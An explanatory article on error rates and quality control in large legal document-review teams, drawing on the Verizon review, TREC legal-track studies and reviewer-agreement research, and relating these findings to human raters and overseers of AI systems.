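# Quality control in large document-review workforces and what it offers human oversight of AI

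## How large document reviews work, and the AI jobs that resemble them

Document review is the stage of a lawsuit or official investigation in which people read one side's files and decide which ones the other side gets to see. In a large American case the files can run to millions of emails, spreadsheets and scans, and for about twenty years law firms have hired large teams of temporary lawyers to read them. Those lawyers often disagree with one another, so the firms have developed ways of checking the work and of showing judges and clients that it can be trusted. AI companies now rely on similar workforces. Some people score a model's answers so that the company can train on the scores, and others check what a model does once the public is using it. How many of the law firms' methods would work for these workforces depends first on how similar the jobs are.

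### Why a lawsuit needs reviewers

Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can demand documents from the other in a process called discovery. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, lets each side request any nonprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence, provided the effort is proportional to the needs of the case. Few countries allow such broad requests. In Germany, a party to a lawsuit has to name the individual documents it wants (Oard and Webber, 2013, *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*).

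A document that falls within the demand is *responsive*, whether or not it would matter at trial. Demands can be vague. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2009) quotes one for every document that reflects discussion of unfair product allocations, or fear of them. A reviewer then has to decide whether an email complaining about a late delivery is responsive.

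Some responsive documents are also *privileged*, most often because they contain confidential advice from a lawyer or because a lawyer prepared them for the case. The company may withhold these, but it must say so and describe them well enough for the other side to assess the claim. Releasing one by accident can expose the company's legal strategy. The rules let the company ask for the document back, but the opposing lawyers cannot forget what they have read, and a court that finds the company careless can rule that it has given up the protection.

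The side that wants the documents writes its request without seeing the files, then has to trust its opponent to search them. The law requires a reasonable effort, not a perfect one, and a lawyer must sign the response to certify that a reasonable inquiry was made. From the start, therefore, the searching side does quality control partly to show outsiders that its search was reasonable.

### Why the work went to contract and offshore lawyers

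When documents were on paper, junior lawyers at the firm read them, and for a while firms handled email the same way, sometimes printing it out first. Oard and Webber report that a reviewer typically needs a few minutes for each document, so the cost of review rises in proportion to the number of documents. RAND's *Where the Money Goes* (2012), by Pace and Zakaras, collected cost data on 57 cases from eight very large companies. Review typically took about 73 per cent of what the companies spent on producing electronic documents, compared with 8 per cent for collecting the files and 19 per cent for processing them. The companies volunteered and picked their own cases, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere.

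The obvious way to save money was to hire cheaper readers. In *Can A $100/Hr Law Firm Staff Reviewer Compete With A $25/Hr Contractor?* (2012), the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton concluded that the staff reviewer could compete if clients understood what the extra money bought. Corporate legal departments began to give the first reading to specialist vendors instead of their usual law firms. Law firms also turned to contract attorneys. In a survey by ILTA, a legal technology association, nearly three quarters of firms relied on them for review, a practice that had been rare not long before.

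Firms had no trouble finding people to do this work. *Down in the Data Mines*, published in the ABA Journal, is an anonymous New York lawyer's account of it. He had lost a job as a law firm associate, carried heavy student debt, and read email for $35 an hour, about 60 hours a week, in rooms of up to 100 people. Reviewers gossiped that the firm billed $180 for an hour that earned them $40. His hourly pay was the same whether he read 30 documents an hour or 100, and finishing early meant looking for the next job sooner. One veteran told him off for reading too many on the first day of a project.

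Other companies sent the work to English-speaking lawyers in India and the Philippines, who were much cheaper still. Pace and Zakaras doubted that this would work for most lawsuits, because of concerns about data security, supervision and the protection of privileged material. They also thought that rates for contract lawyers inside the United States were probably as low as they would go.

### The Verizon review

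The best-documented example of the scale of these reviews comes from Verizon's purchase of MCI, a rival telephone company, in the mid-2000s. The US Department of Justice demanded documents to judge the deal's effect on competition, much as a party to a lawsuit demands them from the other side. Verizon later gave researchers access to the results, and Roitblat and colleagues, including Patrick Oot, who was a senior Verizon litigator, published the figures.

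Verizon collected 2.3 million documents from 83 employees in ten states. Removing duplicates left 1,600,047, which 225 attorneys reviewed over about four months, working sixteen hours a day, seven days a week. The bill was $13.6 million, or about $8.50 for each document reviewed. Verizon gave the government 176,440 items, about one in nine, so each cost about $77 to find.

How fast each lawyer read is less clear. Oard and Webber give a rate of 14.8 documents an hour but also say each lawyer worked nearly 2,000 hours. These figures cannot both be right, because 225 lawyers working that long would have averaged fewer than four documents an hour. Perhaps the sixteen hours are how long the review ran each day, not how long each lawyer worked.

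### One document, from assignment to production

Take an invented email in which a sales manager tells the company's lawyer about a new discount scheme and asks whether it is legal. Lawyers for the two sides have already agreed whose files to search and for which dates. A technical vendor copies the manager's mailbox, removes duplicates and loads the rest into review software.

There the *review manager* takes over, usually an experienced lawyer who works for the vendor. The manager divides the documents into batches and assigns each batch to a *contract reviewer*. Simple operations sort the batches by date. CCB Journal's *The Changing Face of Managed Document Review*, by the review vendor RVM, recommends keeping email threads and near-duplicates together, and estimates that this speeds up review by 10 to 15 per cent. RVM sells this kind of management, which may have influenced the estimate.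 Still, the grouping makes sense, because a reviewer can't understand an email that says only "yes, go ahead" without seeing the message it answers.

The contract reviewer does the *first-level review*, working from a written protocol that defines what counts as responsive and a law-firm briefing that lasts half an hour in the cheapest operations. The reviewer opens our email with its attachments and clicks a few boxes to record whether it is responsive, whether it may be privileged, and perhaps which issue it concerns. Oard and Webber cite an industry estimate that reviewers average 50 to 60 documents an hour. Volunteers in research trials, many of them law students, managed between 20 and 25. The highest claimed rate is 100 an hour, which Pace and Zakaras calculated would leave 36 seconds per document, enough for a trained speed reader to skim about 600 words and take in half of them.

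The batch then goes to *second-level review*. The review manager's team checks some of it by random sample and some by searching for terms that have caused mistakes before. Because our email has a privilege flag, it also goes to an *associate*, a salaried lawyer at the firm running the case, or to a separate privilege team such as the one Verizon used. This reading is expensive because it needs legal knowledge; one company representative complained to Pace and Zakaras of firms that tried to charge $320 an hour for it. The associate blacks out the question to the lawyer, leaves the description of the discount scheme, and records the redaction in a log for the other side. A senior lawyer signs the response. The vendor then delivers the files, a step lawyers call *production*.

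If the contract reviewer had clicked "not responsive", nobody would have opened the email again unless a quality check selected it, because the privilege team doesn't need to read documents that the company won't produce. Reviewers may therefore never revisit a document wrongly marked "not responsive", although several more people would read one wrongly marked "responsive".

### Raters and overseers

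A *rater* judges a model's output for the model's developer. In the simplest version, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and the rater picks the better one. The developer gathers many thousands of these choices and adjusts the model towards the kind of answer raters pick. The work has since become more complex. Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 workers for a 2026 feature in The Verge, found some people writing checklists, called rubrics, that define a good answer. Others graded the rubrics, scored answers against them, or wrote out the ideal answer.

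An *overseer* supervises an AI system that is already in use. Some overseers read conversations that an automatic filter has flagged, for instance because a user seemed to want help with a crime, and decide what to do about them. Others supervise agents, which are AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own. These overseers approve or block a step before the agent takes it, or check the record afterwards to see what the agent bought, deleted or sent.

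Raters are by far the easier group to count, because developers buy much of their work from intermediaries that advertise. The largest include Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI; OpenAI and Anthropic have both been Mercor clients. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). At that rate, it pays out the cost of the entire Verizon review in under four days. Dzieza reports that Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates on its books, but that figure is a poor guide to how many are working in a given week. Handshake, a student job site that entered the business in 2025, now takes in nearly $1 billion a year from it, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.

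Pay varies widely. On 4 December 2026 AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's own tally, showed median advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance ranging from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. General work pays far less. Around 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos through Mercor for $21 an hour when the company ended the project and invited them to do the same job for $16. Advertised rates also overstate what people earn, because projects stop without warning. Mercor's own totals work out to about $135 per contractor per day, or a little over two hours' work at $60 an hour.

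Comparable figures for overseers are scarce, and the two jobs can overlap. One of Dzieza's interviewees scored what looked like real people's conversations with a chatbot, many of them from Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English. An overseer might read the same conversations, but the interviewee was grading the chatbot's tone and how well it followed instructions, and nobody had asked her to look for harm.

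Some evidence suggests that document-review lawyers are moving into this work. Mercor's *Legal Reviewer*, a listing at $60 an hour, calls experience in managed document review "a strong advantage". It asks for people who can follow a written protocol closely, flag defects in large volumes of legal documents and pass ambiguous cases up, a description that would also fit second-level review. In *Document Review Expert (Train AI Models Part Time!)*, Mercor seeks people to evaluate and correct AI responses. OpenTrain, another recruiter, has sought a document-review attorney to write rubrics and give feedback on AI legal work. These listings don't show how many reviewers have made the move. Some recruiters also play down the resemblance. In *Train AI, Shape the Future of Law*, which offers $50 to $60 an hour and up, DataAnnotation assures lawyers that these "are not document-tagging tasks".

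Working conditions in the two jobs are still very similar. Employers in both fields hire educated people by the project, pay them by the hour, give them written instructions and let them go when the batch runs out. But contract reviewers have reason to go slowly, while Dzieza's raters competed for a limited supply of tasks as software timed them to the second, and some worked unpaid with the timer off to avoid seeming slow. The raters also seldom knew whose model they were judging, because managers spoke only of "the client". A contract reviewer at least works on a known case, for a lawyer who will sign the result and against an opponent who would be glad to find a mistake.

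### Measuring a reviewer's work

Four measures are commonly used to describe how well people do this sort of job. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer goes through 1,000 documents, and the lawyer in charge of the case then reads all of them too. We assume for now that the lawyer's decisions are correct.

| | Lead lawyer: relevant | Lead lawyer: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer: relevant** | 60 | 20 | 80 |
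| **Reviewer: not relevant** | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all documents that are truly relevant, 100 out of 1,000, or 10 per cent. (The Verizon reviewers marked 9.5 per cent of their collection as responsive.) *Recall* is the share of the relevant documents that the reviewer found, 60 out of 100, or 60 per cent. *Precision* is the share of the documents the reviewer marked relevant that truly are, 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent. Lawyers generally worry more about recall. Low precision wastes money and annoys the other side, but low recall can lead a judge to tell the jury that it may assume the missing documents were damaging.

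*Kappa* measures agreement between two people and does not require either of them to be right. The reviewer and the lead lawyer agree on 940 documents, or 94 per cent, which sounds excellent. But most of the documents are irrelevant, and two people who mostly say "no" will agree a good deal by luck. The reviewer says "relevant" 8 per cent of the time and the lawyer 10 per cent. If they decided independently, they would both say "relevant" on 0.8 per cent of documents (0.08 × 0.10) and both say "not relevant" on 82.8 per cent (0.92 × 0.90), which makes 83.6 per cent agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could have been:

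κ = (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.63

A reviewer who marked every document "not relevant" without opening it would still agree with the lead lawyer 90 per cent of the time, but their recall and kappa would both be zero.

Accuracy becomes more misleading as prevalence falls. If one agent action in 1,000 is harmful, an overseer who approves everything is right 99.9 per cent of the time but catches none of the harmful actions. Recall is a better measure, but it is hard to get because somebody has to find the harmful actions that the overseer let through. Recall and precision don't apply to raters who choose the better of two answers, because they have no hidden set of relevant items to miss. Their work can instead be judged by whether a second rater, or a more expert one, would have made the same choice.

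## How often reviewers get it wrong

Measuring a reviewer's recall or precision requires knowing the right answers, and in a real case the lawyer best placed to supply them has no time to read everything. Researchers have tried two ways around this problem. Some give the same documents to several teams and count how often the teams agree. Others ask a senior lawyer to settle the disputed documents, then score the reviewers against those rulings. With both methods, researchers have found far more error than lawyers tend to expect.

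### Re-reading the Verizon documents

About two years after Verizon answered the Department of Justice, two new teams re-read a random sample of 5,000 documents from the review, and Roitblat and colleagues compared the results. Each team had five people who knew the subject and reviewed documents for a living. Neither team knew how the original attorneys had marked the documents.

The original attorneys had marked 488 of the 5,000 documents as responsive. Team A marked 238 of those 488 (49 per cent) and Team B marked 263 (54 per cent). Each new team marked more than twice as many documents in total as the original attorneys had, so stricter standards don't explain the omissions.

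They did not agree much better with each other:

| | Team B: responsive | Team B: not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team A: responsive** | 580 | 629 | 1,209 |
| **Team A: not responsive** | 858 | 2,933 | 3,791 |
| **Total** | 1,438 | 3,562 | 5,000 |

The teams made the same decision on 3,513 documents (580 + 2,933), or 70.3 per cent. To calculate kappa, we need to know how often they would agree by chance. Team A marked 24.2 per cent of the documents "responsive" and Team B marked 28.8 per cent. Two teams deciding independently at those rates would both say "responsive" on 7.0 per cent of documents and "not responsive" on 54.0 per cent, so they would agree on 61.0 per cent.

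κ = (0.703 − 0.610) / (1 − 0.610) ≈ 0.238

The two teams both marked 580 documents as responsive, only 28 per cent of the 2,067 that at least one of them marked. Their level of agreement was less than a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Agreement with the original review is worse after correcting for chance, although the raw percentages are higher, at 76 per cent for Team A and 72 per cent for Team B. Kappa is 0.16 and 0.15, because the original review marked so few documents as responsive that luck alone would have produced about 70 per cent agreement. By comparison, two raters who each pick the first of two answers half the time would agree on 50 per cent by luck, so 76 per cent agreement would give them a kappa of 0.52.

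Patrick Oot, the Verizon litigator who co-wrote the paper, then ruled on the 1,487 documents the teams had disagreed on. He sided with Team A on 796 and Team B on 691. About three-quarters of the time, he sided with the team that had marked the document "not responsive".

In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (2011), the lawyer Maura Grossman and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack used Oot's rulings to build a second answer key. They accepted Oot's view where the teams had disagreed and the teams' shared view everywhere else. Measured against that key, Team A had 77 per cent recall and 61 per cent precision, and Team B had 84 per cent recall and 56 per cent precision. Measured against the original review, the same decisions by Team A had 49 per cent recall and 20 per cent precision.

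The original review, which cost Verizon $13.6 million, found 216 of the 955 documents marked responsive in the new key, or 23 per cent. That may not be its true recall, because Oot looked only at disputed documents, so any mistake the two new teams shared counts as a correct answer. Even after his rulings, the new teams had marked 19 per cent of the sample as responsive, about twice the original rate. The difference looks more like a broader reading of the government's request than a lapse of attention. Roitblat and colleagues declined to say which documents were truly relevant, because they did not think anyone's judgements were consistent enough to settle the question. Roitblat also had an interest in showing that people are unreliable, because he worked for OrcaTec, a company whose software competes with human reviewers, though the counts in the table don't depend on anyone's opinion of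 software.

### Seven teams and no winner

The two-year gap makes the Verizon comparison hard to interpret. *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality* (Barnett and Godjevac, 2011) reports on a trial in which every team started from the same briefing. A company choosing a review vendor gave the same 28,209 documents to five vendors and to its outside law firm, whose answers it planned to use to identify the best vendor. When that didn't settle the matter, the company compared the vendors with a second law firm that had reviewed the same documents.

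Each of the seven teams had six to seventeen attorneys. They got about three hours of training on the case, an hour on the software, a written protocol, a coding manual and a binder of background material. This is much more than the half-hour briefing the cheapest operations give. Each team also ran its usual quality checks before handing in its work, so the results reflect what a client would have received, not raw first-level decisions.

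The teams judged each email and its attachments together as a "family", and 12,130 families were usable. The strictest team marked 2,799 of them (23 per cent) as responsive, and the most generous marked 6,570 (54 per cent). In a lawsuit, the choice of team could have more than doubled what the other side received.

| Teams that marked the family responsive | Families | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 7 | 1,063 | 8.8% |
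| 6 | 1,239 | 10.2% |
| 5 | 1,129 | 9.3% |
| 4 | 1,257 | 10.4% |
| 3 | 1,038 | 8.6% |
| 2 | 991 | 8.2% |
| 1 | 1,243 | 10.2% |
| None | 4,170 | 34.4% |

All seven teams agreed on 43 per cent of families, mostly that they were not responsive. Of the 7,960 families that at least one team thought responsive, all seven teams marked only 13 per cent responsive. The rest were spread almost evenly from one vote to six. Nearly one family in five split the teams four to three, so replacing one team could have changed the majority decision.

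Some of this disagreement arises because the teams marked documents responsive at different rates. A team that says "responsive" 23 per cent of the time can't fully agree with one that says it 54 per cent of the time, and Barnett and Godjevac calculate that unanimity could not have exceeded 69 per cent. Seven teams marking families at random, each at its own rate, would have been unanimous on about 3 per cent. So the teams did share an understanding of the case, though they set very different thresholds for responsiveness.

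Pairs of teams agreed on 75 per cent of families on average, with kappa ranging from 0.34 to 0.70. Even the worst pair agreed more closely than the two Verizon teams. The shared training may have helped, but the documents were also different and a larger share of them were responsive, so nobody can say how much difference the training made.

The trial didn't establish which team was the most accurate, because the company decided that neither law firm's answers were good enough to judge the others by. The team that marked 54 per cent may have been careless or thorough. Barnett and Godjevac worked for Autonomy, a firm that offered e-discovery consulting, and they recommended using software for the easy documents. As with the Verizon study, their commercial interest gives more reason to doubt the recommendation than the counts.

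### Scoring reviewers against a senior lawyer

Measuring reviewers' accuracy requires treating someone's reading as correct. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly research exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, included a mock lawsuit for several years. In 2009 the files were 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Lawyers wrote a complaint and seven requests for documents. For each request, a senior lawyer called the topic authority had the final say on what was responsive.

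Eleven teams competed to find the documents using any mix of software and people. To score them, the organisers asked human reviewers to judge a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. A team that thought a reviewer had misjudged a document could appeal to the topic authority. Grossman and Cormack used the authority's rulings to score the reviewers as well. They estimated how the reviewers would have done on the whole collection, and compared them with two teams that had used software to choose which documents people should read.

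| Request | Who reviewed | Reviewers' recall | Reviewers' precision | Software-assisted recall | Software-assisted precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" commodity deals | Law students | 75.6% | 5.0% | 77.8% | 91.2% |
| Deals under an accounting rule, FAS 140 | Law students | 79.9% | 26.7% | 67.3% | 88.4% |
| Meeting financial forecasts | Professionals | 25.2% | 12.5% | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | Professionals | 36.9% | 25.5% | 76.2% | 84.4% |
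| Football and gambling on it | Professionals | 79.0% | 89.0% | 76.1% | 90.7% |
| **Average** | | **59.3%** | **31.7%** | **76.7%** | **84.7%** |

The gap in average precision between the reviewers and the software-assisted teams is far too large to be due to chance. The gap in average recall is not statistically significant, because the reviewers matched the teams on three requests and fell far behind on the other two.

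The spread is more useful than the average to anyone running a workforce. Recall ran from 25 to 80 per cent and precision from 5 to 89 per cent. Lawyers from professional review companies produced the two lowest recall figures, but they also did very well on a request about football. Most people can recognise an email about fantasy football, but it is much harder to tell whether a message bears on the company's chances of meeting its forecasts. The difficulty of the question seems to have mattered more than who was answering it, although students and professionals never worked on the same request, so the two effects can't be separated using this table.

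Even careful reviewers can have a precision of only 5 per cent when very few documents are relevant. The published figures imply that only about 2,500 of the 836,165 documents, or 0.3 per cent, concerned prepay deals. The law students would have found about 1,900 of those and wrongly marked about 36,000 others as responsive. Those 36,000 would have been about 95 per cent of the documents they marked responsive, but only a little over 4 per cent of the irrelevant documents.

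### What the reviewers missed

A missed document matters less if lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it was responsive. Grossman and Cormack therefore looked at 211 documents that professional reviewers had rejected but that both a software-assisted team and the topic authority considered responsive. They took all of them from the requests about football and about destroying documents, because outsiders could understand those requests.

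Grossman and Cormack judged 137 of the misses to be plain errors. One employee had written, "I'll be shredding 'till 11am", and a professional reviewer decided this had nothing to do with destroying documents. Another reviewer rejected an email asking a colleague for $80 in fantasy football dues. In 67 cases the reviewer had misread the rule. The topic authority wanted to include automatic warnings that a mailbox was nearly full, for example, since they prompt people to delete things. A reviewer might reasonably have thought them too trivial to count. Only 7 documents were truly arguable, such as a message about where to store some original guarantees. Grossman and Cormack give the shares as 65, 31 and 4 per cent.

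These shares probably make the reviewers look more careless than they were. The organisers had told competitors to appeal only clear violations of the guidelines, which would have kept many borderline documents from reaching the topic authority. Grossman and Cormack also sorted the documents themselves, already knowing the official answer for each one. The shredding email is still a clear mistake, and the professionals made many like it. *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, also by Grossman and Cormack, takes up the wider question of whether most disagreement between reviewers is error or honest difference of opinion.

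### How far to trust the TREC scores

The appeals are the weakest part of the scoring. Competitors had no reason to appeal a decision that agreed with their own, so a mistake that both the reviewer and the software made would be counted as correct. Competitors also overlooked a few errors they could have appealed. Both problems make the reviewers look more accurate than they were.

Other features of the process worked against the reviewers. A successful appeal could only lower a reviewer's score, and it raised the competitor's. Competitors could also argue their case, but reviewers could not reply. In 2009 the topic authorities, who were senior lawyers, upheld 78 per cent of appeals. The next year they had to rule without seeing the competitors' arguments, and the figure fell to 38 per cent. The answer key therefore depended partly on whether competitors could argue their case. Perhaps their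 arguments had pointed out passages that the lawyers would otherwise have missed, or perhaps they had simply swayed the lawyers.

Cormack also had a stake in the result, because he took part in the University of Waterloo's entry, which supplied four of the five software-assisted results. He and Grossman chose the two competitors most likely to beat human reviewers, knowing that those two had done best on these requests. They corrected the statistics for having picked two from eleven, and the gap in precision remained. Even so, they compared the best software-assisted work of 2009 with ordinary reviewers. The choice of competitors matters less for the reviewers' own scores.

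It is harder to say how well those scores carry over to paid work. The law students were volunteers with little training, and the review companies donated their lawyers' time. Nobody checked the first decisions, whereas in a real case second-level review would remove some of the 36,000 false alarms. On the other hand, the reviewers had detailed written guidelines and read a sample with an unusually high share of responsive documents. Grossman and Cormack suspect that boredom would have made them less accurate over the full collection, where most documents are irrelevant.

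Other comparisons give similar results. In 2008 TREC reviewers re-judged some documents from earlier years. Roitblat and colleagues report that the reviewers agreed with the previous decision 71 per cent of the time, but accepted only 58 per cent of the documents that earlier reviewers had called relevant. Other professions have the same problem. Ellen Voorhees, a researcher at the institute that runs TREC, had professional information analysts judge documents for search topics that colleagues had written. Two analysts found 53 and 62 per cent of the documents that the topic's author considered relevant. Barnett and Godjevac cite a study of medical coders, who translate doctors' notes into billing codes. When coding radiology notes, they agreed with one another 47 per cent of the time and with their own earlier work 64 per cent of the time, although they had thousands of codes to choose from.

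Voorhees concluded that 65 per cent recall at 65 per cent precision was about the practical limit for any search system, because people agree with one another no better than that. The figure reflects how much one group of analysts disagreed over one set of topics, though lawyers have sometimes quoted it as a general ceiling. The professionals who reviewed the football emails did much better.

### Are some reviewers much better than others?

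An average recall of 59 per cent could come from a team of mediocre reviewers, or from one where a few excellent reviewers make up for some very bad ones. The difference matters to a manager because the second team could improve quickly by replacing its worst members.

William Webber, an information scientist at the University of Maryland, re-analysed the 2009 TREC results for individual reviewers. OrcaTec's *On Some Selected Search Secrets* (2012) reports that he found a few people who, on some requests, had higher recall and precision than the best software-assisted entry. The e-discovery blogger Ralph Losey took this to mean that reviewer quality matters most.

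OrcaTec had an interest in defending its software, but its objections to Losey's conclusion are sound. Each reviewer typically judged a single batch of about 500 documents, and no two reviewers judged the same document. A high score might therefore reflect skill, an easy batch or luck. Appeals also distort the scores, because a reviewer whose decisions nobody appealed would score 100 per cent on everything, whether or not the decisions were right.

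Luck alone can produce large differences between reviewers' scores. If a batch of 500 documents contains 50 relevant ones and every reviewer has a true recall of 60 per cent, about one reviewer in twenty will still score below 46 or above 74 per cent. If only five documents are relevant, one extra miss lowers the score by 20 points. Webber's result gives a manager good reason to look for differences between reviewers, but one batch is too little evidence to fire anyone.

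Legal training is not a reliable sign of quality either. *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?* (Webber, 2012) describes an experiment in which two final-year high-school students used the topic authority's detailed guidelines to judge documents from the Enron request about destroying documents. Their agreement with the official answers, measured by kappa, was 0.56 and 0.64, compared with 0.32 for the professional reviewers on that request.

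The comparison isn't quite fair. Webber gave the students equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant documents, and kappa tends to be higher on a balanced set than on one where relevant documents are rare. But competitors had appealed about 80 per cent of the students' documents, so the set was probably harder than average. Results from two students on one request can't show that teenagers generally make better reviewers than lawyers, but they do make it difficult to argue that only someone with a law degree can do the job.

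### What to assume before measuring anything

A manager with no figures yet should assume that a first-level reviewer finds about 60 per cent of what the person in charge would want found. The figure might be 80 per cent if the relevant items are easy to recognise, as in the football request, but it could be 25 per cent if the definition calls for judgement. Two reviewers reading the same items will probably disagree on about a quarter of them. The manager can use these figures to start a budget, but should replace them as soon as there is a sample to measure.

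The obvious remedy is to have two people read everything and keep whatever either of them marks. The Verizon sample gives some idea of how much this helps. The two new teams found 49 and 54 per cent of the documents that the original attorneys had marked responsive, and 72 per cent between them. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have found 76 per cent, so they tended to overlook some of the same documents. Combining their selections would also have left someone more senior with 2,067 documents to sort through, or 41 per cent of the sample.

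None of these studies measured people who oversee AI systems, and reading an agent's log is different work from reading email. But if overseers performed like document reviewers, they would miss many rare harms, and most of their flags would be false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 agent actions are harmful, and an overseer catches 60 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the harmless ones, about the law students' rate on prepay deals. The overseer would catch 60 harmful actions, miss 40 and raise nearly 4,000 false alarms, so about one flag in 68 would be a real problem. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 per cent would improve that to about one in 18, but the overseer would still miss the same 40 harmful actions.

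The manager should expect raters to disagree, but shouldn't assume the lawyers' percentages apply to them. Raters choosing between two answers agree by chance at a different rate, and there may be no senior person whose preference decides which answer is right. A developer that collects only one judgement per item will never see the disagreement, because every item in its data will appear to have a clear answer.

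The manager also can't rely on the team's own sense of how well it has done. In a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, discussed by both Roitblat and colleagues and Grossman and Cormack, legal searchers looked through about 40,000 documents from a case about a San Francisco train that had failed to stop at the end of the line. They kept changing their keywords until they were satisfied that they had at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20 per cent. They were searching by keyword, not reading every file, but a reviewer who has marked the shredding email "not responsive" has as little reason as they did to suspect that anything is missing.

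## Finding out why reviewers disagree, and correcting it

When two reviewers disagree about an email, the manager needs to know whether the rule is vague or a reviewer was skimming before choosing to rewrite the rule or retrain the reviewer. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about which problem is more common.

### Error or difference of opinion

Barnett and Godjevac, who analysed the seven-team trial, attribute the disagreement to the yes-or-no question. They argue that documents are relevant to varying degrees, so each reviewer has to settle on a personal cut-off. Briefings should bring the cut-offs closer together, but Barnett and Godjevac doubt that any affordable amount of checking could make them match exactly. On this view, the team that marked 54 per cent of the files as responsive may have understood the case as well as the team that marked 23 per cent.

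In their 2012 article on inconsistent review, Grossman and Cormack argued instead that nearly every document has a right answer and that reviewers get many of them wrong. To show how much people can disagree about a plain fact, they made up a game in which they asked eleven prominent people in e-discovery, mostly lawyers and judges, to pick out which of 25 drawn letter T's were taller than they were wide, without using a ruler. Height and width differed by more than 5 per cent in every T, so none was borderline.

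The eleven players gave nine different sets of answers. Judging by the published scores, nine of the 25 T's were taller than wide. Two players picked none of the 25 as taller. Another picked 22, including all nine correct ones, and so agreed with those two on only three T's. The best player got 24 right.

Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that a question is a matter of opinion. The two players who picked nothing agreed perfectly and missed every tall T, so high agreement doesn't prove much either. But the players also behaved much as Barnett and Godjevac would predict, setting their cut-offs at different points along a range from squat to tall T's. We can call some of them wrong only because anyone can measure the T's with a ruler.

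No instrument can measure whether a document is responsive, so Grossman and Cormack relied on the topic authorities, the senior lawyers who had the final say in the TREC exercise. They sampled about 620 first-level decisions that an authority had reversed, covering all seven requests. One of the two sorted the documents into clearly responsive, clearly not responsive and arguable. Only about 5 per cent were arguable, though they had expected most to be. The authority had clearly been right about nearly 90 per cent, and the first reviewer had clearly been right about the rest. In one first-level error, a reviewer took the phrase "rip it to shreds" as evidence of document destruction. In another, a reviewer marked an email about baseball as responsive to the request about football.

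The true share of arguable documents may be higher than 5 per cent, because Grossman and Cormack looked only at decisions that an authority had reversed. Competitors may never have appealed some borderline documents, or may have appealed them and lost. Grossman and Cormack doubted that there were many such documents, but said that only a larger study could count them. Both acknowledge that they took part in the exercise, and they published the documents so that others could check their sorting.

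A small retest also casts doubt on how clear the "clear" documents were. Grossman was the authority for the request about destroying documents. When Cormack sorted 100 of her rulings, he contradicted one and called nine others arguable. Grossman then judged those ten documents again without seeing any of the earlier decisions. She repeated her ruling on five, reversed it on three and called two arguable. She considered eight of the nine documents that Cormack had called arguable to be clear, including all three on which she reversed herself. These were the hardest documents in the batch, so she would presumably be far more consistent on the rest. Even so, an expert's confidence that a document has only one reasonable answer is weak evidence that it does.

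The documents themselves seem to cause some of the errors. In *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users' Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery* (Wang, 2011), eight students each judged 100 documents for each of four TREC requests. For two of the requests, an authority had reversed the first reviewer's judgment on half the documents. If the first reviewers had just been inattentive, the students should have found these documents no harder than the others, but all eight did worse on them. On the request about financial forecasts, agreement between pairs of students (kappa) ranged from −0.02 to 0.47 on the reversed documents and from 0.26 to 0.77 on the others. A hard document can still have a right answer, but telling reviewers to concentrate may not help them find it.

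A law firm doesn't have to settle the argument, because one senior lawyer certifies the response to the other side and, as Webber points out, the reviewers' job is to apply that lawyer's idea of relevance. A reviewer who judges relevance differently has made an error, even if the judgment is reasonable. The manager still has to find out what caused the error.

### How a low overturn rate can hide missed documents

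Managers can watch for errors by tracking the overturn rate, the share of checked decisions that a more senior reviewer reverses. In the TREC exercise, the authorities overturned 28.8 per cent of the reviewers' "responsive" decisions but only 2.6 per cent of their "not responsive" ones. Given those figures, a manager would probably worry about false alarms and not check the "not responsive" documents any further.

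But every reversed "not responsive" decision is a responsive document that the reviewer missed, and there were 1,100 of them. The reviewers had correctly marked 3,834 documents as responsive (5,386 minus the 1,552 that the authorities reversed). They had therefore missed 1,100 of 4,934, or 22 per cent. The same sum for each request, using Grossman and Cormack's counts, gives these results:

| Request | "Not responsive" decisions | Reversed | Overturn rate | Responsive documents in sample | Share missed |
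|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" deals | 5,605 | 101 | 1.8% | 341 | 30% |
| FAS 140 deals | 5,462 | 469 | 8.6% | 2,097 | 22% |
| Financial forecasts | 5,296 | 186 | 3.5% | 248 | 75% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 7,024 | 169 | 2.4% | 224 | 75% |
| Energy schedules and bids | 4,289 | 50 | 1.2% | 799 | 6% |
| Contacts with financial analysts | 6,860 | 0 | 0.0% | 185 | 0% |
| Football | 7,377 | 125 | 1.7% | 1,040 | 12% |
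| **All** | **41,913** | **1,100** | **2.6%** | **4,934** | **22%** |

The overturn rate doesn't even rank the requests correctly. It makes the FAS 140 reviewers look the worst, although those who worked on forecasts and document destruction missed more than three times as large a share of the relevant documents. The prepay and football reviewers have almost the same overturn rate, but the prepay reviewers missed 30 per cent and the football reviewers 12 per cent. The overturn rate compares the misses with a huge number of irrelevant documents, but the other side in the lawsuit cares what share of the relevant ones the reviewers missed.

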